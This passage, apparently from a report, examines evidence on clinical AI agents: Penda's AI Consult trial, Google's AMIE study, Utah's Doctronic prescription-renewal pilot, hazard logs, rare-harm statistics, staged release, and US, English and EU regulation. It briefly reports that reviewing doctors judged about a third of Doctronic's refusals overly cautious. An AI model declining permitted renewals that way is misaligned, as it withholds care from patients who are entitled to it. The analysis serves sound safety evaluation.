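The panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts. It rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases.

Only 82 alerts were rated below "mostly safe", so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to sound advice. In this sample, neglected good warnings were a much bigger problem than unsafe ones.

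However, a review of red alerts can't reveal the dangers that the tool missed. In the earlier study by Korom and colleagues, doctors found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's last signal about treatment was green, compared with 68% of those where it was red. An officer who treats a green signal as approval would therefore be relying on it too much.

#### Why rare harm remains possible

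There were 33 serious adverse events during the trial, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none to the tool. Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without were hospitalised or died. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with either a large reduction in the odds or almost a doubling.

Even if the tool seriously harmed none of the 4,693 patients in its group, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about one in 1,600. Penda sees about 400,000 patients a year, so at that rate the tool would seriously harm about 250 of them. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in such rare events would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

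### Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic

AI Consult advises a clinician, but other systems talk to patients directly. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested one of these, Google's AMIE, at a large primary care practice in Boston (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study. Patients with an urgent care appointment first had a text chat with AMIE, which asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. The clinician received the transcript. Of the 100 patients who completed the chat, the analysis covers the 98 who also attended their appointment.

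A doctor watched every chat live through screen sharing. The rules required the doctor to stop it if there was

- an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress caused by the chat
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

No chat met any of these conditions, but in three cases the supervisor added something for the patient. One asked further questions to rule out an emergency, another explained when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

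It is encouraging that no chats were stopped, but with 100 chats the true rate of stops could still be about 3%. The patients were also at fairly low risk, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and people seeking help for their mental health. Nobody needed to go to an emergency department, so the study could not show whether AMIE would send a patient there in time. Supervisors also spoke to the patient straight after each chat to correct any errors they had noticed. The result therefore applies to AMIE with a doctor watching, which is far more supervision than most clinics could provide.

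AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 90% of patients, and its first choice was right for 56%. Blinded doctors found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of their diagnoses or the safety of their plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was unequal because the clinicians could examine the patient, read the chart and see AMIE's transcript. A sample of 98 may also be too small to detect a real difference in safety.

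Clinicians who returned a survey and had read the chat transcript found it helpful in 75% of cases, and in 57% they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. Nobody can tell whether those changes improved care, because the study had no control group of patients who went to their appointment without a chat. The design suits an early check on whether a system is safe enough to test in a larger trial.

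### Automated prescription renewals in Utah

A programme in the US state of Utah is meant to let AI renew existing prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. A system made by the company Doctronic interviews patients and decides whether to grant the renewal. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the programme covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state officials waived the laws that forbid AI to handle prescriptions, and that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

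Doctronic's system cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In the first phase, a licensed clinician must still authorise every request. Doctors would check a 10% sample in the second phase and random cases in the third, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

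Fierce Healthcare also reports results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. Where they wanted more information first, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors approved the renewal. The system declined the other 28% of requests. Doctors agreed with 69% of these refusals and considered the rest overly cautious.

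The 97% approval rate is less reassuring than it seems because the second doctor reviewed only the first doctor's objections, which could raise the rate but never lower it. Of every 1,000 requests, the system would renew about 720. The first doctor would question about 65 of those, and both doctors would question about 22. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

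A more serious problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. Suppose the 71-year-old woman asks to renew her ramipril, and the system doesn't collect her latest potassium result, which was 6.1. The system would assess the renewal as appropriate, and so would a doctor who read only its summary. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record.

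The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that each refill requires a fresh assessment, including checks for side effects and new drug interactions, and called for the programme's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, saying that a doctor was reviewing every decision. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

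The department's argument is sound for the first phase but not for the later ones. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious incidents after about three months, but during that time clinicians could block a bad renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. To measure the effect on patients, Utah would have to compare their outcomes, such as missed doses and hospital admissions, with those of similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. The programme has meanwhile grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems have signed on, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

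### Transfer to other clinics

Randomisation makes a comparison fair within the clinics that took part, but results may differ in other clinics. Penda is a private urban network with its own laboratories and pharmacies, regular audits and years of experience with decision support. An earlier system with fixed rules, together with other improvements, had already raised guideline adherence there from 40% to over 90%. AI Consult might therefore help more in clinics that start from a lower standard, or less in clinics without a laboratory, where officers can't order the tests it recommends.

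Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the trial's main analysis (1.5%) were over 55, so the trial provides very little evidence about people like the woman with kidney disease and diabetes who was taking several drugs. The NHS medication reviews suggest that such patients are harder to advise. The trial also used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a newer model could give better advice or make different mistakes.

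During Penda's quality-improvement study, the tool also ran silently for the officers who did not have access to it and recorded the alerts it would have shown. One of these officers' patients, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died. The hidden record contained several red alerts that called for a closer check of the heart and lungs. Other hospitals can run a tool silently before exposing any patient to its advice. This can show how many alerts the tool would produce and which emergencies it would flag or miss among their own patients, but not whether busy staff would act on the alerts.

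## Turning the evidence into a decision to deploy

A silent run shows a hospital how an agent performs on its own patients, but someone still has to decide whether that performance is good enough. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence for that decision so that others can check it. Suppliers to the health service in England already write safety cases. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists the documents it expects: a risk management plan, a safety case report and a hazard log, a dated record of what could go wrong and what the supplier has done about it.

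### Building a safety case

Suppose a general practice wants an agent to review blood tests for patients like the 71-year-old woman with a potassium of 6.1. The practice first writes down the intended use. The agent reads each new result for an adult patient together with the full record, including free-text notes, and sends a doctor a draft list of actions within an hour. It cannot order tests or contact patients, and it does not cover pregnant women or people on dialysis. This intended use determines which evidence is relevant. The Kenyan trial would count for little, because only 1.5% of its patients were over 55.

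Next, staff list the hazards, meaning anything about the agent or its use that could lead to harm. The group needs a doctor, someone who knows the laboratory and someone who knows the record software. *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (2026), a review of 113 publications, sorts agents' failures into seven categories that can serve as a checklist: faulty reasoning, hallucination, misuse of tools, memory failures, automation bias, attacks or unfamiliar inputs, and unequal treatment of different groups. The practice should add omission, which has no category of its own, because omissions made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

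The group then rates how likely each hazard is and how severe the harm would be. Suppose the practice gets 10,000 blood results a year, 50 of them with a potassium of 6.0 or more. In tests, the agent failed to recommend an urgent repeat in 10% of such cases. At that rate, it would make five such omissions a year, all in the severe tier.

Controls are measures that make harm less likely or less serious. A doctor who reads every result might catch half of the five omissions, which leaves 2.5 a year. If the laboratory also phones the practice about every potassium of 6.0 or more, and the call gets through nine times in ten, that leaves 0.25 a year, or one every four years. This calculation assumes that the controls fail independently, but if the laboratory files a sample under another patient's name, the agent, the doctor and the phone call all fail.

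A group can easily count the same control twice. NHS England's template for the hazard log has one column for the initial risk and another for existing controls. *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 Standards Part 6* (2025), published by Safehand, a company that trains people to use these logs, describes wide disagreement about what belongs in each column. In this example, the initial risk could be five omissions a year, or 2.5 if the doctor's reading counts as normal practice. A group that started from 2.5 and then listed the doctor as a control would halve the figure again and report 1.25, which is half the real risk.

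Each claim in the argument also needs its own evidence.

| Hazard | Potential harm | Control | Evidence that could address it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent omits the urgent repeat of a potassium of 6.1 | Severe | The laboratory phones about every result of 6.0 or more | Runs on stored records of patients with high potassium; a log of whether the calls got through |
| It reports a normal ECG that she never had | Severe | Software blocks any test result with no matching entry in the record | Sentence-by-sentence checks against the whole record; planted false details |
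| It uses her old eGFR of 52 and continues metformin | Moderate or severe | An ordinary program applies the threshold to the latest value | Paired cases with an eGFR of 31 and 29, each with older values in the record |
| It proposes an SGLT-2 inhibitor despite the nurse's note on frailty | Moderate | The draft has to quote what the record contains about frailty | Review of real records by clinicians who have not seen the agent's answer |
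| The doctor approves a wrong draft without checking it | Up to severe | The doctor writes a plan before opening the draft | An experiment with planted errors and deleted recommendations |
| The agent sends so many alerts that staff ignore them | Up to severe | Only listed results can trigger an alert | A silent run that counts alerts; a trial in working clinics |

Examination scores appear nowhere in the table, because a high score would not rule out any of these hazards.

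For the doctor who approves drafts unchecked, the 2026 review offers an automation bias index. It compares how often clinicians accept advice from AI with how often they accept the same advice from a colleague:

index = (acceptance of AI advice − acceptance of a colleague's advice) / acceptance of a colleague's advice

If doctors accept 60% of wrong drafts labelled as AI and 50% of the same drafts labelled as a colleague's, the index is 0.2. If they accepted 60% of both, the index would fall to zero even though they would still accept just as many wrong AI drafts, so the practice should also report the acceptance rate for wrong advice.

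Finally, the practice judges the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it, narrow the agent's intended use or reject the agent. If nobody can show that the laboratory's calls get through, for example, the practice could limit the agent to cholesterol and thyroid results. The people who write a safety case often want the product to go live, so a sceptical colleague should look for missing hazards before anyone signs it.

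### The arithmetic of rare harm

Some harms are so rare that a large test may not contain a single one. If an agent causes severe harm with probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a test of 1,469 cases, the size of the Kenyan audit, found no severe harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no severe harm. If one patient in the test is severely harmed, the upper limit becomes about 4.7/*n*, and the number of cases needed rises to about 47,000.

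The formula assumes that the cases are a random sample of the patients the agent will later advise, and that they are independent. Suppose the 1,469 cases came from 30 clinicians with about 49 patients each, and differences between clinicians accounted for 2% of the variation in outcomes. The cases would provide about as much information as 750 independent cases, and the upper limit would double to 0.4%.

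It also assumes that somebody notices every harm. If follow-up finds only half of the injured patients, the limit doubles again, to 0.8%. Harms caused by omissions are probably the hardest to detect. If the woman has a cardiac arrest at home because nobody repeated her potassium test, her family and the ambulance crew have no reason to connect it with a draft that never mentioned potassium.

Testers need far fewer cases when they select those where a known hazard could occur, though this works only for hazards that somebody has listed. In the practice above, 0.5% of blood results show a potassium of 6.0 or more. If the agent recommends the urgent repeat in all of 300 such cases, its omission rate among them is probably below 1%, or at most one omission per 20,000 blood results (0.005 × 0.01). Testers would need 60,000 randomly chosen results to reach the same limit.

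The formula doesn't work when patients often come to serious harm for reasons unrelated to the agent. Measuring how much of that harm the agent causes then requires a comparison group, and even the Kenyan trial was too small to measure it.

### Choosing the comparator

How much remaining risk is acceptable depends on what the agent is compared with, and regulators have not settled on a comparator. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, raises the question but sets no policy. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possible comparators from it, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". For software that advises a doctor, the FDA paper also suggests measuring how well the doctor and the software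 perform together.

A panel's consensus is the standard closest to perfect care, and it works well for finding errors, which is how NOHARM's ratings use it. If approval required meeting that standard, almost everything would fail, including many clinicians. Penda's officers, for instance, would have failed in about half of their visits, even with AI.

One argument for using the average clinician as the standard is that patients already accept it whenever they see a doctor. But the FDA's paper doesn't specify whether that clinician should be a generalist or a specialist, and NOHARM used cases that generalists had already found hard enough to refer. An agent that matches the average error rate can still be more dangerous in one respect, because a model that tends to miss potassium problems endangers patients at every practice that uses it, whereas a doctor with the same weakness endangers only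 their own patients.

Comparing the agent with no care makes sense where no clinician is available. Every language model beat the do-nothing reply in NOHARM, so even the weakest would meet this standard. But few people have no alternative. In the Oxford experiment, members of the public who used a search engine or their own knowledge did at least as well as those with a chatbot. Products meant for people who already have the worst care would also have to meet only the lowest standard.

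The fairest way to judge an agent for a particular use is usually to compare it with the care patients would otherwise get. Suppose doctors at a practice take three days to read blood results, and the agent flags 45 of the year's 50 dangerous potassium results within an hour. Although the agent falls short of perfect care by missing five, it improves on the current service, because 45 patients get help sooner and the other five wait three days, as before. But if the doctors come to trust the agent and stop reading unflagged results, those five patients will get no help. The safety case therefore has to state what staff will stop doing once the agent is in use.

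### Silent running and staged release

The FDA's paper calls silent running "shadow deployment". Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get such products approved, lists it second among five ways to confirm laboratory results, in rising order of rigour:

1. tests on past patients' data
2. shadow deployment
3. conversations with trained actors
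4. clinicians' judgement of real cases
5. a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

Developers would set their scoring rubrics and acceptance criteria in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). A hospital can do the same before it begins a staged release. The plan below is a hypothetical example.

| Stage | Who sees the drafts | Drafts with no severe error needed to move on | 95% upper limit |
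|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Reviewers only | 300 | 1% |
| Supervised | Two volunteer doctors | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| General | All doctors | 30,000 to confirm | 0.01% |

If an agent's only severe error were omitting an urgent repeat test for five patients in 10,000, it would pass the first stage 86% of the time and the second 22% of the time. A single practice could not complete the last stage alone. It would take three years at 10,000 results a year, and no practice could afford to have doctors check every draft. Practices would have to pool their data and rely on incident reports and sampled audits, which miss some errors.

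Incident reports mostly contain errors that somebody noticed, such as a wrong drug in a draft. To find omissions, staff have to audit a random sample of the results that the agent did not flag. If 300 unflagged results contain no missed problem, up to 1% of the rest could still contain one.

#### Retesting after a change

The evidence for an agent applies to the version that staff tested. A new model, a reworded prompt or an updated guideline collection can each change the advice, and the practice may not know about the change. In its paper, the FDA asks how device makers should detect changes that a model's developer makes on its own. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to catch such changes. Companies in the US can also agree some changes with the FDA beforehand in a predetermined change control plan (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on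 Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

Retesting takes less of a doctor's time if the old and new versions run on the same cases and the doctor reads only the answers that differ. Each version should run several times, because in the NHS medication reviews the same model often flagged different patients when run repeatedly on identical records. When a guideline changes, the answer key has to change too.

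The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch covers one version and one population, while monitoring continues as both change. The firm sells help with such systems, but its argument is sound for common, easily seen errors. It is much weaker for rare harm. If an agent seriously harms one patient in 10,000, about 30,000 patients have to use it before there is a 95% chance of at least one case, and someone still has to recognise that case.

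### What regulators require

#### United States

The FDA's rules apply only if the software counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the law. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG tracing.
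- It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result in the record or a clinical guideline.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The practice's agent would probably meet the first two criteria, since the guidance lists a potassium value in the record as medical information. The third normally requires the software to give a list of options. But if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements.

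The fourth criterion is harder to apply. Software for urgent decisions fails it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the reasoning. In two of the FDA's examples, a program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, can fall outside the device rules, while one that uses a digoxin level to judge the risk of poisoning and recommend the antidote is a device. Advice to repeat a potassium test within a day falls somewhere between the two. At a March town hall recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a risk of harm within 24 hours does not always rule software out, and that language models can meet the fourth criterion.

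This exemption depends on a doctor's review, which proved to be an unreliable safeguard in the randomised experiments. The FDA warns in its guidance that automation bias can make professionals follow wrong advice or fail to act when nothing prompts them. The FDA may never have reviewed an agent that falls outside the device rules, so the agent's legal status is not evidence that it is safe.

The August discussion paper could eventually lead to stricter tests. It grades risk by how independently the software acts and how serious an error would be. By Innolitics' account, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks as less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Developers would have to test the finished product instead of the underlying model, including its dosing for patients with poor kidney function. Sending every patient to the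 emergency department would count as a failure. An automated grader would have to be independent of both the product's maker and the model's developer.

Comments closed on October 19, and formal policy could still be months or years away, according to Covington's August analysis. The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports grading risk in this way but wants refinements (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to answer for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is reasonable for the model's own errors, but a developer cannot know whether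 a practice has stopped reading unflagged results.

#### England

In England, the standard DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health software to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. A separate standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital or practice to assess the risks of using the software in its own setting. A practice therefore can't rely on the manufacturer's safety case alone. For example, the manufacturer does not know whether the local laboratory phones the practice about high potassium results.

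NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states that health and care bodies must currently "have regard to" the standards. Newer laws allow a stricter duty to comply, which can also cover IT suppliers, and future versions of the standards are likely to use it. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* is less exact and describes compliance as legally required.

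The current versions of the standards date from 2018, before language models entered clinics. In 11 focus groups, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers identified AI as a gap in the standards and asked for stronger monitoring after launch. A public consultation on the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

#### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies to software with a medical purpose. Most medical devices that use AI need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against the regulation. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that these devices count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds requirements on data quality, logging, human oversight and monitoring.

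Those extra requirements were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027. The amended law moves that date to 2 August 2028, and the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's summary. The amendments were in force by the end of July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The timetable may matter less if the EU adopts a December 2025 proposal to make the device rules the main framework and limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices.

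### General-purpose chatbots

These rules depend largely on what the maker intends the software to do, so a chatbot sold for general use can fall outside them even if millions of people ask it about their blood tests. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) found that two popular models readily gave the kind of decision support that would normally make software a medical device, although neither had FDA authorisation for that use.

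US policy on software for patients is hard to reconcile with the FDA's own definitions. Under the FDA's guidance, software that supports or gives medical recommendations to patients is a device. But in January 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said the agency would not shut down tools like ChatGPT over an inaccurate result if they were "simply providing information", as Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reports. He made an exception for major safety concerns.

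ChatGPT Health can read users' health records and explain test results, but OpenAI says in its marketing that it is not a diagnostic or symptom-screening tool. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* argues that this disclaimer is not enough to exempt the tool from FDA regulation. The argument is somewhat persuasive, given how often the tool underestimated emergencies in the structured triage test.

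England's standards cover software that a care organisation deploys, and the EU's high-risk rules for medical products apply to a chatbot only if it counts as a medical device. A doctor who pastes the woman's results into a personal chatbot account may therefore get the same advice that the practice's approved agent would give, but without a hazard log, an alert from the software when the model changes, or a record for an auditor to check.
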